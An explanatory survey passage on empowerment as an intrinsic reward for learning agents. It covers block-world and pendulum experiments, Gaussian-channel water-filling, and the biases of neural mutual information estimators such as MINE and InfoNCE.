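Recalling the maze and box results in 2008, Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that empowerment identifies important states but does not specify how to reach them. Under the simplest rule, a greedy one, the agent simulates each possible action, calculates the empowerment of the resulting state, and takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) tests a greedy agent with a five-step horizon in a grid of four rooms. Every step used up energy, food in the corners restored it, and the agent could not move without it. The agent went to the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells, and fetched food when its energy ran low. It kept going back and forth between the middle and the food indefinitely, and visited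 little of the rest of the grid.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues were arguing for a rival principle, which rewards an agent for the variety of its future actions and states. An agent built on that principle visited all four rooms. The comparison favours this agent because it was designed to produce variety. But the empowerment agent behaved as one would expect, since a reward for potential empowerment gives an agent no reason to use its options.

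### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

An agent that can alter its world can make a better place for itself instead of looking for one. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani tested this in a small three-dimensional block world loosely based on Minecraft. On each turn the agent has twelve actions. It can move in four directions, pick up or put down a block in any of the six adjacent positions, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. It can carry one block at a time, and it falls if there is nothing beneath it.

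The horizon was 15 steps, which allows about 15 quadrillion sequences, too many to try them all. Working outwards from the starting state doesn't help much, because every arrangement of the blocks is a different state. The researchers therefore had the agent try 1,000 random sequences from each state it was considering and count the different positions it ended up in, ignoring where the blocks were. The agent then took whichever action led to the highest count.

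In a world without randomness, such a count can miss reachable states but can't include unreachable ones. A state that a random sequence reaches with probability p appears at least once in m samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If one sequence in a thousand leads to a state, 1,000 samples will miss that state 37% of the time. The agent therefore favours places from which many different sequences lead to each destination. Salge, Glackin and Polani saw an advantage in this, since blocking one route to such a destination leaves others open. The errors also vary from turn to turn, which can make a greedy agent leave a spot where every available action would otherwise look slightly worse than staying.

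#### The effect of the body

In the first experiment, three agents with different bodies each spent 1,000 turns in a copy of the same world, which was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the bottom five layers. The standard agent, which could climb one block at a time, usually dug down and used the blocks to build something like a staircase to the upper levels. An agent that could fly dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could not get out of a hole.

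All three agents used the same rule for choosing actions, so the differences came from their bodies. The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each agent would have in the others' worlds. The climber had more empowerment on its staircase than the flyer would have had there, and the flyer had more in its shaft than the climber would have had.

An agent can value options it does not use. The climber's empowerment rose until about turn 700, and then the climber more or less stayed at the top of its stairs. The empowerment of the agent that couldn't climb included all the positions it could reach by digging, but it never dug because it would not have been able to get back up. Salge, Glackin and Polani mention a variant called sustainable empowerment that counts only states from which the agent can return.

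Researchers can also keep the world fixed and vary the agent's body. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to design a sensor for an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. The sensor could have up to 20 detectors, and its output identified the detector receiving the strongest signal. Each design's score was its four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each detector. For agents up to 11 cells from the source, the best designs were compact clusters that gave the source's approximate location. For agents 12 or more cells away, they were arcs that gave only its direction. When the researchers kept the sensor fixed and evolved the agent's actions instead, many different designs did equally well.

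#### Bridges, islands and caves

The second block-world experiment added lava, which kills any agent next to it. A dead agent's commands have no effect, so it has one possible future position and an empowerment of log₂ 1, or 0, which makes a separate penalty for dying unnecessary. A stream of lava divided the world in two, and the agent started on the smaller side. Nearly every agent promptly took a block from a safe distance, put it over the lava and crossed.

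The agent produced this plan-like behaviour by comparing only the states one action away. Picking up a block raised the count because, in some of the 1,000 imagined sequences, the agent now placed it over the lava and crossed. Placing the block then raised the count again. A greedy rule can therefore produce a useful series of actions if each action improves the score and the benefit falls within the horizon.

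In the third experiment, lava spread across the surface from the opposite corner every five turns. At first, all the agent's actions scored between 55 and 65 positions, so its choices depended largely on sampling error. As the lava approached, the differences between the scores grew. Most often, the agent placed a block on top of the lava and stood on it. Sometimes this left it on a single-block island, where it did nothing. The next most common response was to dig a hole, cover it and excavate tunnels underneath. In other runs, the agent stopped the lava with a dam and a trench.

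No agent died in about 50 trials. The researchers did not compare these agents with randomly acting ones, but luck is unlikely to explain their survival because the lava spread over the whole surface. The result is less impressive as learning, since the agents could simulate exactly what the lava would do.

Islands were the most common outcome, even though agents in tunnels ended up with more options than agents on islands. This is probably because the score drops sharply when an agent first enters its hole and recovers only after more digging. A greedy agent will rarely accept such a drop, so it often settles for a situation that is poor by its own measure.

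### What the small worlds leave out

At each turn, the block-world agent simulated up to 180,000 steps in a perfect copy of its world, so it did not have to learn the rules from experience. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that an agent that does have to learn them may mistake an unexplored place for one where outcomes are random, and so avoid a place that would have given it more influence.

What the agent built also depended on what the designers chose to count. Its reward was the number of positions it could reach, and staircases and bridges help an agent move. The paper suggests that an agent rewarded for influence over the blocks around it might build quite different things. Similarly, counting the inventory in Crafter gives an agent a reason to collect and make things.

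The sampling method doesn't work in noisy worlds either, because it counts every state that occurs as one the agent can bring about, even if it occurs by chance. An agent whose only button set the lamp at random would score 1 bit, although it has no influence over the lamp. Blahut–Arimoto gives the correct value of 0, but it isn't practical for 15 quadrillion sequences, and the researchers left noisy block worlds for later.

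None of these agents had a task either, so the experiments could not show how empowerment trades off against task reward. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measure this trade-off on grids by restricting the channel capacity calculation to distributions over action sequences that meet a minimum expected return. Suppose an agent in an open cell earns a point for going north and nothing for the other three moves. With no minimum, its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. If it must average at least 0.7 points, it has to go north at least 70% of the time, and its empowerment falls to 1.36 bits. If it must earn the full point every time, its empowerment is 0.

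## Continuous control, and why influence-seeking agents balance unstable bodies

A pendulum can have any angle and speed, so a computer can't list its states as it can the cells of a grid. Pushes of slightly different strength also lead to slightly different states. If the calculation treated all these states as distinct, an agent with five possible torques (twisting forces) would have log₂ 5 bits of influence in a single step from every state, and an agent that could apply any torque would have infinitely many bits.

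The usual solution is to add noise. Jung and colleagues add a small random error to each simulated outcome, which can be thought of as the limited precision of a robot's motors or sensors. Outcomes that lie closer together than the typical error then count as nearly the same. They draw 200 samples of the outcome of each action sequence and run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on them. This still requires a finite list of sequences, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the list's length. The noise level also has to suit the task, because too little gives every state almost the maximum score and too much makes every action seem to have no effect. Jung and colleagues found suitable levels by trial and error.

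### The linear Gaussian channel

Salge and colleagues describe a faster approximation, which also allows pushes of any strength. It relies on the fact that doubling a small push roughly doubles its effect. The state at the end of the horizon is then

x_T ≈ x̄_T + F u + ε.

Here x̄_T is where the body would end up without pushes, and u lists the pushes within the horizon. The matrix F gives the effect of each push on each part of the final state, and ε is Gaussian noise. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) uses the same form and adds the noise to keep the capacity finite.

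The approximation is linear only in the pushes. We have to recompute F for every starting state, and the differences in F make some states score higher than others. The term x̄_T does not affect the score because it is the same whatever the agent does.

Singular value decomposition splits F into separate patterns of pushes. One pattern might be a steady push in one direction, and another a push to the left followed by a push to the right. Each pattern moves the final state along its own axis, so the agent has several independent channels. If a pattern of unit size moves the state by a distance s, and the noise has variance N, the pattern's gain is ρ = s²/N.

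The agent has a limited power P, the average squared size of its pushes, to divide among the patterns:

C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + ρᵢpᵢ), with Σ pᵢ = P.

Because of the logarithm, each additional unit of power brings less information than the one before, so it can pay to put some power into a weaker pattern. The best division is

pᵢ = max(μ − 1/ρᵢ, 0).

Engineers call this water-filling, by analogy with a tank that has one column for each pattern, where the floor of column i is at height 1/ρᵢ. If we pour in P units of water, it settles at level μ, and its depth in each column is the power for that pattern.

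Suppose one pattern moves the state by 2 units and another by 1 unit, and the noise variance is 1. The gains are 4 and 1, so the floors are at 0.25 and 1. With a power of 1, the water rises to 1.125. The strong pattern gets 0.875 of the power and the weak one gets 0.125, and the capacity is

½ log₂ 4.5 + ½ log₂ 1.125 = 1.17 bits.

An even split would give 1.08 bits. With less than 0.75 units of power, the water wouldn't reach the higher floor, so the agent would use only the strong pattern.

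Now suppose we cut the noise variance a hundredfold. The gains become 400 and 100, the best division of power is almost even, and the capacity rises to 6.66 bits. We can now distinguish the body's final states more finely, although the agent pushes no harder and the body moves no further. Because the capacity grows without limit as the noise shrinks, the number of bits means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing states under the same noise.

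### Why an upright pendulum scores high

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, work out the matrix for a pendulum that receives three pushes, a₁, a₂ and a₃, at short intervals Δt. If we measure the angle from the upright position and each push by the speed it adds, the result is

final angle = drift + 2Δt·a₁ + Δt·a₂

final speed = drift + (1 + (g/l)Δt² cos θ₂)·a₁ + a₂ + a₃,

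where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the pendulum's length and θ₂ is the angle it would reach after two steps without any pushes. Only one entry depends on where the pendulum starts, namely the effect of the first push on the final speed. Since cos θ₂ is 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, a one-metre pendulum with steps of 0.1 seconds multiplies the first push by 1.098 when upright and by 0.902 when hanging. At the top, the push tips the pendulum a little and gravity pulls it further in the same direction. At the bottom, gravity pulls it back.

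This difference grows quickly with time. Suppose a push gives the same pendulum a speed of one degree per second. If it was upright, it will be 0.73 degrees from its starting position after half a second and 3.6 degrees after one second. If it was hanging, it will be 0.32 degrees away after half a second, and after one second it will have swung back almost exactly to where it started. An agent at the top can therefore use small pushes to produce a wide range of later angles, but an agent at the bottom can't. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes the weakly driven pendulum in similar terms.

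*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) shows how this generalises to other bodies. It calculates how much a push affects a later state by multiplying the push's immediate effect by the amplification at every step in between. Physicists use the same product of amplifications to calculate Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast two almost identical starting states move apart. For weak pushes, the capacity is a function of how much pushes affect later states, so an agent that increases its empowerment moves towards states where its pushes have the largest effects.

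However, the agent gets no credit for sensitivity it can't use. Tiomkin and colleagues define "control Lyapunov exponents", which include only the directions in which the agent can push. Chaos in a part of the body that the motor doesn't affect would add nothing to the agent's score.

The advantage of being upright also depends on the type of noise. In the pendulum experiment of Tiomkin and colleagues, the noise in the capacity calculation is an error in observing the final state, and this error is the same size at the top as at the bottom. If the noise came mainly from wind instead, an upright pendulum, being unstable, would amplify the wind's pushes along with the agent's, and much of the advantage would disappear.

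Like the hiker who stays on the peak, an agent attracted to instability ends up holding a body still because its score stays high only while it can reach many different future states.

### Swinging up and balancing

Tiomkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre. Holding it horizontal takes a torque of 9.8 newton metres, but the motor could supply only 1, so the agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. The agent knew the equations of motion, calculated empowerment half a second ahead, and always took the action that led to the highest value. Starting from the bottom, the pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds, and the agent then kept it there with torques far below the limit.

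Two variants of the measure brought the body upright in about 10 seconds. One used the control Lyapunov exponents, and the other used the effect of a single initial push on the whole path that followed. The maps of the original measure and both variants resembled the value function that standard control methods produce when a designer rewards the upright position.

The same rule also raised a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. The agent couldn't push the links in arbitrary directions, so a high score at the top didn't guarantee that it could balance there. Tiomkin and colleagues were surprised that it did. In another test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart by pushing only the cart.

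A rule that looks half a second ahead can carry out a 13-second manoeuvre because the score also depends on speed. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, point out that the best states on the way up have almost the maximum speed, while the best speed at the top is low. The score therefore rises as the pendulum gains energy, so the agent can swing it up by seeking higher scores, without planning the whole swing.

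Jung and colleagues had already obtained similar behaviour with their sampling method, which they tested on three simulated bodies with known dynamics. Their pendulum had a stronger motor, with five possible torques of up to 5 newton metres, but still too weak to lift the pendulum directly. The agent looked three steps ahead and compared 125 torque sequences. It swung the pendulum up and balanced it in almost the same way as a controller the researchers had optimised for that task.

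The second body was a bicycle moving at constant speed, which the agent could steer or lean to either side. A lean of more than 12 degrees counted as a fall, after which no action had any effect, so the empowerment was zero. Jung and colleagues started the bicycle at 11 angles and 13 rates of tipping, and the agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts. In many of the other cases, no controller could have saved it. One failure close to the limit was due to sampling error and disappeared when the researchers used more samples.

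The third test was the acrobot, a two-link body like a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. The agent looked five steps ahead, swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there. This test is weaker evidence for balancing than the other two, because one of the agent's three actions was a ready-made balancing controller. Once in the handstand, the agent could have balanced by choosing that action every time. The controller worked only close to the handstand, though, so the agent still had to get there and decide when to use it.

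Jung and colleagues attribute the success of such short horizons to the smoothness of these systems, in which empowerment rises towards the best state even from far away. They contrast these systems with a taxi that can pick up a passenger on a five-by-five grid. A waiting passenger raises the taxi's three-step empowerment only when the taxi is within two cells, so empowerment can't guide the taxi from further away. They leave open which properties a system needs for empowerment to guide an agent from a distance.

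### Learning the dynamics from experience

All of these agents had access to the true equations of motion. In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues made the agent learn how the pendulum moves using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. When the agent was unsure what an action would do, it scored the outcome closer to the maximum possible empowerment. This encouraged it to try unfamiliar actions instead of avoiding places that only looked unpredictable.

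The agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, an algorithm that learns both the dynamics and a task reward, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely the researchers divided the states into cells. The comparison isn't entirely fair to RMAX, which had to visit the cells one by one, while the Gaussian processes could generalise from a few examples. RMAX also finished with a better task score, about 78 against 56, as expected, since the other agent never saw the task reward.

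Karl and colleagues used neural networks to handle larger bodies. One network learned the dynamics, and another learned to infer an action from the states before and after it, which gives a variational lower bound on the mutual information. A third learned the policy, so the agent didn't have to calculate empowerment while it was acting. They tested the method on four systems:

- On a pendulum with known equations, the policy swung up and balanced.
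- A ball in a box, whose dynamics the networks had to learn, moved away from the walls, which absorb any push towards them. In the middle, where it couldn't reach a wall within the horizon, all positions scored the same and the ball had no preference.
- Four balls in one box, each with 40 laser distance readings, avoided the walls and were less likely to bump into each other. But they also stayed closer together than balls that moved at random, partly because the readings change more when another ball is near.
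- A two-legged robot with 24 sensor readings learned to balance. If it fell, it could move its legs but little else.

Karl and colleagues illustrate the robot's balancing with pictures and do not give a success rate.

The policy added up one-step empowerment along its path, which could miss the joint effect of several actions. Karl and colleagues checked this by repeating the pendulum experiment with five-step empowerment and the single-ball experiment with ten-step empowerment. The results were very similar, so in these two systems the one-step sum was an adequate substitute for multi-step empowerment.

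#### Learning a Gaussian channel

A learned model can also supply the matrix for water-filling. In *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) obtained the matrix this way from images. They called the mutual information between actions and states MIAS, and used "empowerment" only for its maximum in a given state.

The effect of a torque on the pixels of an image is far from linear. Zhao and his co-authors therefore trained one network to compress each pair of 64-by-64 images into a list of numbers (two images are needed to show speed) and another to compress each sequence of actions. A third network took the compressed starting pair and produced a matrix A, so that multiplying A by the compressed actions predicted the compressed final pair. Further networks were trained to reconstruct the original images and actions, so that compression would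 not discard necessary information. They then calculated the empowerment by water-filling on A.

The method assumes that the noise in the compressed space always has a variance of 1, but the networks determine the scale of that space. Doubling all the compressed states would raise every gain fourfold without changing the agent's influence. The researchers added a penalty that holds the average squared size of the compressed numbers near 1, so that values from different training runs would be comparable.

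The resulting map of the pendulum looked much like one calculated from the true equations. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, with empowerment as its only reward, swung the pendulum up and balanced it. But the networks had learned from random actions and random starting positions, so the agent didn't have to find the upper positions by itself to learn about them.

In the paper of 2020, Zhao and colleagues named the method Latent-GCE and let the agent's own policy collect the data. They compared it with two variational methods, the one by Karl and colleagues and an earlier one that Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende published in 2015:

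| Test | Latent-GCE | Karl and colleagues | Mohamed and Rezende |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a box: does the agent move to the centre? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pendulum: does the map match the true one? | Yes | Yes, but less smooth | No |
| Pendulum: does the agent balance it consistently? | Yes | No | No |
| Pendulum from images: does the upright position score high? | Yes | Not compared | No |

Zhao and colleagues also trained each method ten times on several tasks. Latent-GCE's estimates of average empowerment settled sooner and varied less between runs, relative to their size, than those of the other methods, possibly because it trains two sets of networks while the variational methods generally need three. The evidence that its estimates are correct is the match with the true pendulum map, not the agreement between runs, since ten runs could share the same error.

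They describe their estimator as unbiased, but water-filling gives the exact capacity only of the linear channel that the networks have learned, and the real dynamics may not fit that channel. A poor fit can make the estimate too high or too low, whereas a variational lower bound is too low on average. As printed, the capacity formula in both Zhao papers and in Tiomkin and colleagues uses the distance s where the standard formula has s²/N. This changes the number of bits and can occasionally reverse the ranking of two states.

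Latent-GCE needs fewer samples than the methods it was compared with, but still needs many. On the pendulum, the map converged after about 200,000 steps and the policy after about a million. Jung and colleagues' agent needed about 1,500 steps on its own version of the pendulum, but it had only five torques to choose from and used a statistical model well suited to such a small problem.

Neural networks have the advantage of handling images and more complicated bodies. Zhao and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a horizon of 64 steps, and it stayed upright for episodes of 200 steps, although they compared it only with a hopper that moved at random and fell over. The test on a pole attached to a cart had stronger comparisons. Empowerment brought the pole upright about as fast as a reward that penalised every deviation from vertical, and final performance was similar.

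### When balancing is what the designer wants

Jung and colleagues describe their three tasks as survival tasks, where the agent has to avoid states in which it can no longer do anything. The bicycle fits this description very well because a fall takes away all the agent's influence. An agent rewarded for keeping its influence therefore has a reason to stay upright, which is also what the designer wants. The two-legged robot is a similar case.

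The pendulum is different, because hanging down isn't fatal. The agent can always swing it up again, and prefers the upright position only because the pendulum is more sensitive to its actions there. Designers don't always want that sensitivity. A crane operator, for example, usually wants the load to hang still, but an influence-seeking agent would try to move it out of that position. Sensitivity also magnifies the effects of the controller's mistakes and delays. Tiomkin and colleagues say that maximising empowerment might make a system unstable, though they don't expect this when the agent's power is limited. They leave the formal analysis to future work.

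A designer may also want a state that nothing in the dynamics singles out. Jung and colleagues give the example of holding the pendulum at an oblique angle. They consider this a less natural task than balancing it, but holding a tool at 40 degrees is an ordinary task for a robot arm.

Even where balance is useful, a task may require more. The standard reward function for the two-legged robot rewards moving forward quickly and penalises falling and using too much torque. Karl and colleagues got the robot to balance without any of these rewards or penalties, but not to walk. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that their greedy rule could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot, and suggest combining empowerment with specific goals.

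Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel tried such a combination with a ball that had to get through a wall to reach a goal. It could take a short, narrow tunnel or a longer route through a wide one. Empowerment was lower in the narrow tunnel, where the ball kept bumping into the sides. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal, plus its empowerment at each step multiplied by a weight β. As the researchers raised β, the agent increasingly preferred the wide tunnel. This shows only that the agent would accept a longer journey for more room to move. The researchers call it a gain in safety, but nothing in the narrow tunnel could harm the ball.

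## Estimating influence from samples with neural networks

The Gaussian channel suits a body that moves roughly in proportion to small pushes, but it is less suited to all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a key opens a door. In such cases, researchers usually estimate influence directly from transitions (s, a, s'), each made up of a state, an action and the resulting state. A neural network learns from many transitions how closely actions and results are connected. The methods differ in what the network has to learn and in how they fail.

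### Guessing the action from its result

The simplest method uses the backward version of the formula, H(A|s) − H(A|S',s). Written as an average E over the agent's actions and their outcomes, it is

I(A;S'|s) = E[log₂ p(a|s,s') − log₂ π(a|s)].

The agent knows π(a|s), because that is its own policy. It doesn't know p(a|s,s'), the true probability that a was the action that led from s to s'. We therefore train a network q(a|s,s'), called an inverse model or decoder, to guess the action from the states before and after it. Replacing p with q lowers the average by

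E[log₂ p(a|s,s') − log₂ q(a|s,s')].

This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. The result is a variational lower bound, which David Barber and Felix Agakov described in 2003:

I(A;S'|s) ≥ E[log₂ q(a|s,s') − log₂ π(a|s)].

The quantity in brackets can serve as the reward for a single step. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability. If the decoder gives the true action a probability of 0.9, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.25), or 1.85 bits. If it gives the true action only 0.1, the reward is −1.32 bits, so a single reward can be negative even though mutual information can't.

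On the slippery floor, where one move in five goes in a random direction, even a perfect decoder is sometimes wrong. The observed movement matches the chosen move 85% of the time. A decoder that assigns that move a probability of 0.85, and each of the others 0.05, gives a reward of 1.77 bits when it is right and −2.32 when it is wrong. The average is 1.15 bits, the exact mutual information. An overconfident decoder that assigns 0.99 to the most likely move lowers the average to 0.75 bits, and an untrained one that assigns 0.25 to every move lowers it to 0. The agent therefore receives little reward where the decoder has not yet learned what the agent's actions do.

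The bound holds only for transitions that the decoder hasn't memorised. When the agent faces the screen of random noise, the estimate could be 2 bits even though the agent has no influence, if the decoder is tested on the few transitions it was trained on.

One could instead predict the next state and use the forward version of the formula, but Belikov explains why this is usually harder. From an open cell, the agent can reach four next states, but only one action explains any given move. A simple model that predicts a single most likely position, with some spread around it, would predict a position in the middle of the four.

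With continuous actions, q and π are probability densities, which can exceed one, and the reward can grow without limit. Belikov recommends adding noise and limiting the actions, the same remedies as for the Gaussian channel.

The reward is hard to compute for a sequence of actions if the agent reacts as it goes along, because the formula needs the overall probability of the sequence given the starting state, which means averaging over every path the agent might have taken. Even if the average is correct, the agent can be rewarded for actions that influence nothing. In Belikov's example, a robot sees a series of k random cards and waves its left hand for red and its right hand for black. If the cards stay on the table, a decoder can infer all k actions from them at the end, so the reward is k bits. We can avoid the averaging by using the probability of each action given the card the robot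 has just seen. The reward is then correctly 0 if the cards stay on the table, but it is no longer a mutual information, and it falls to −1 bit per card if the dealer removes each card.

### From pixels to empowerment

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, extended the inverse model to images and sequences of five actions. They wanted potential empowerment, so they also needed the best distribution of action sequences, which they called the source. For a given decoder, the best source gives each sequence a weight that depends on how well the decoder recognises it:

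weight(a) = 2^u(a), where u(a) = E[log₂ q(a|s,s')].

Empowerment is the logarithm of the sum of these weights. In the corner of the grid, for example, the decoder identifies each of the two free moves with probability 1, so each has weight 1. It can't distinguish the two blocked moves and gives each a probability of ½, so each has weight ½. The sum is 3, so the empowerment is log₂ 3, the same value that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives.

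With long sequences there are too many weights to add up, so Mohamed and Rezende trained two more networks. One represents the source, and the other estimates the logarithm of the sum directly from the current state. After training, a single pass through that second network gives the state's empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende also limited the entropy of the source to keep it from spreading indefinitely. Because the empowerment value is a fitted approximation, it can be too high, unlike the average of the original bound.

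A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, far too many for the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The new method needs much less computation, and the amount grows only in proportion to the horizon and the number of actions.

To check the method, Mohamed and Rezende compared its maps with exact ones in rooms of at most 400 states. Both sets of maps had their highest values at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a world of two rooms. In the two-room world, the correlation between estimated and exact values rounded to 1.00, but R², which measures how well one set of values accounts for the other, was 0.90. The method probably got the size of the values somewhat wrong but ranked the cells correctly, and an agent that simply moves to the highest value needs only the ranking.

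They then turned to worlds with too many states for an exact calculation. The network saw the whole image, so nobody had to decide whether to include a box's position in the state. Estimated influence was low near a fixed box and high near a movable one, as in the original 2005 grid. In a world with a locked door, it was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards.

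Some of these agents also acted on the estimates, using the greedy rule. As lava spread through a maze, one agent walled off the entrance to a corridor and stayed safe behind it. In a physics simulation, the agent was a ball that a second ball chased, and each capture moved the agent to a random position. Empowerment was highest away from the pursuer, and the agent learned to escape.

These results come from small worlds with a short horizon, and the check against exact values covered only worlds where nothing but the agent moved. The method also did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' later test on a pendulum.

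### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

A decoder has to assign a probability to every possible action, which is awkward when actions are complicated. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, avoided this with a network T(x,y) that only gives each pair a score. The training data are a batch of real pairs, such as actions and their outcomes, and a second batch made by shuffling the outcomes so that they no longer belong to their actions. The method, known as MINE, uses a bound by the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. In bits, it is

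I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[T(x,y)] − log₂ E_shuffled[2^T(x,y)].

Training adjusts the network to maximise the right-hand side. The first term rewards high scores for real pairs, and the second penalises high scores for shuffled ones. The best score for a pair is the logarithm of how many times more common it is among real pairs than among shuffled ones, plus any constant.

The second term is the weak point. If an agent can select any of 1,024 settings on a panel with one button press, its influence is 10 bits. A button appears with its own setting 1,024 times as often in real samples as in shuffled ones, so the best score for a match is 10. Mismatches never appear in real samples, so their score should be as low as possible; suppose the network gives them −20.

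With 64 shuffled pairs, there is a 94% chance that none match by accident. In that case, the second term is −20 and the estimate is 30 bits. If exactly one pair matches, the average of 2^T is 1,024/64, or 16, and the estimate is 6 bits. We get the correct value of about 10 bits only by averaging over many times more than 1,024 pairs. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that an estimate of this kind from a limited sample is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

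Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that better training can't solve this. Even with perfect scores, the average over n shuffled pairs, whose true value is 1, has a variance of at least (2^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in bits. With 64 pairs, the variance for the ten-way switch is at least 0.14, which is tolerable. For the panel it is at least 16, which means a standard deviation of at least four. Each additional bit of influence roughly doubles the number of pairs needed for the same precision.

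Belghazi and colleagues had a theorem suggesting that far fewer samples would be enough. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof, which applied an inequality for bounded quantities to the scores instead of to their exponentials. With the error corrected, the required number of samples grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

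A related bound, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), removes the logarithm from the second term, so that its estimates, averaged over many batches, give a true lower bound. But its variance grows in the same way. Song and Ermon instead limited how much any single shuffled pair could contribute to the term. In one benchmark, this reduced the variance almost a hundredfold compared with NWJ and left a similar bias, although limiting the scores can itself introduce bias.

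#### A game with few rewards

*Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (Kumar, 2018) used MINE to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare. The agent was a DQN, a standard network that learns the value of each action. Its reward was the estimated mutual information between its action and the next state, plus any points from the game. A fixed random network first compressed each stack of four screens to 64 numbers, because predicting raw pixels is difficult.

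The agent with the added reward consistently left the first room and collected points, while an agent rewarded only by the game's points collected none. The estimate was probably usable because the game has 18 actions, which limits an agent's influence to 4.17 bits per step. However, the second agent is a weak comparison because it never found a reward, and a bonus for novelty might have produced the same improvement. Kumar also had no exact values to check the estimates against.

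### Picking the right outcome from a batch

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the third common estimator, InfoNCE. It turns estimation into a multiple-choice question. Given an action, the network has to pick the outcome that belongs to it from a batch of K outcomes, only one of which is its own. Its average error is

L = −E[log₂ (2^f(x,y) / Σ 2^f(x,yⱼ))],

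where f is the network's score and the sum runs over all K outcomes. The bound is

I(X;Y) ≥ log₂ K − L.

The estimate is 0 when the network guesses at random, because its error is then log₂ K. It reaches its maximum of log₂ K when the network always picks the right outcome and its error is 0. With a batch of 64, the estimate can't exceed 6 bits, however much influence the agent has.

The ceiling shrinks the estimated differences between places. The true difference between a panel with 100 settings and one with 1,000 is 3.32 bits, but with a batch of 64 and perfect scores, InfoNCE gives about 5.4 bits for the first and 5.9 for the second. An agent using these estimates would have little reason to prefer the larger panel. Doubling the batch raises the ceiling by only one bit but quadruples the number of pairs to score.

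Poole and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of 20-dimensional variables with known mutual information. With a batch of 64, InfoNCE's estimates varied little but stopped at its ceiling, while NWJ's went higher but fluctuated widely. They then constructed a family of bounds between the two, with a ceiling of log₂(K/α), where K is the batch size and α is adjustable. On the harder of their two problems, the best α was 0.01, which gives a ceiling of 12.6 bits. None of the methods was both steady and accurate when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

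Poole and colleagues also examined how well the estimates show which way to change a network to increase the true information. Bounds close to InfoNCE did best when the information was low and batches were small, while bounds close to NWJ did best when the information was high and batches were large. An inaccurate estimate of the information can therefore still be useful for training.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, go further and argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their modified version gave much better estimates, but it didn't improve the learned representations for later tasks. This suggests that inaccurate estimates do little harm when the goal is to learn useful representations. They are a bigger concern for an intrinsic reward, because the agent compares the estimated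 amounts when it decides where to go.

### Shuffling between different places

MINE and InfoNCE both need mismatched pairs, and the easiest way to make them is to swap outcomes within a batch. This measures the wrong quantity if the batch contains transitions from different places. For example, if a state and action from the kitchen are paired with an outcome from the garden, the network can detect the mismatch from the locations alone, without considering the action. Belikov shows that such shuffling estimates I((S,A);S'), which treats the current state as another input and so counts the 10 bits of a dial that never moves as the agent's influence.

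Using the mutual information between the next state and the current state and action as a reward can discourage exploration. It equals H(S') − H(S'|S,A), and the first term describes the whole batch, so it is the same for every transition in it. Only the second term distinguishes one step from another, and the agent can lower it by staying in a few places where outcomes are easy to predict. Belikov points out that TWISTER, a method for learning world models, already trains a network with an InfoNCE loss of this kind. An influence reward based on that loss would have the same flaw.

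One solution is to take the mismatched outcomes from the same starting state. Kumar trained a model of the game's dynamics so that the agent could compare the actual next state with those that other actions would have produced. Another is to train a second network on the two states without the action, and subtract its score from that of the first. An inverse model avoids the problem because it always receives the current state and needs no mismatched pairs.

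### How much a sample can prove

The difficulties of MINE and InfoNCE are partly due to a general limit. McAllester and Stratos proved that it applies to any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the true distribution. With at least 50 samples, there is at least a 96% probability that the method returns a value no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits.

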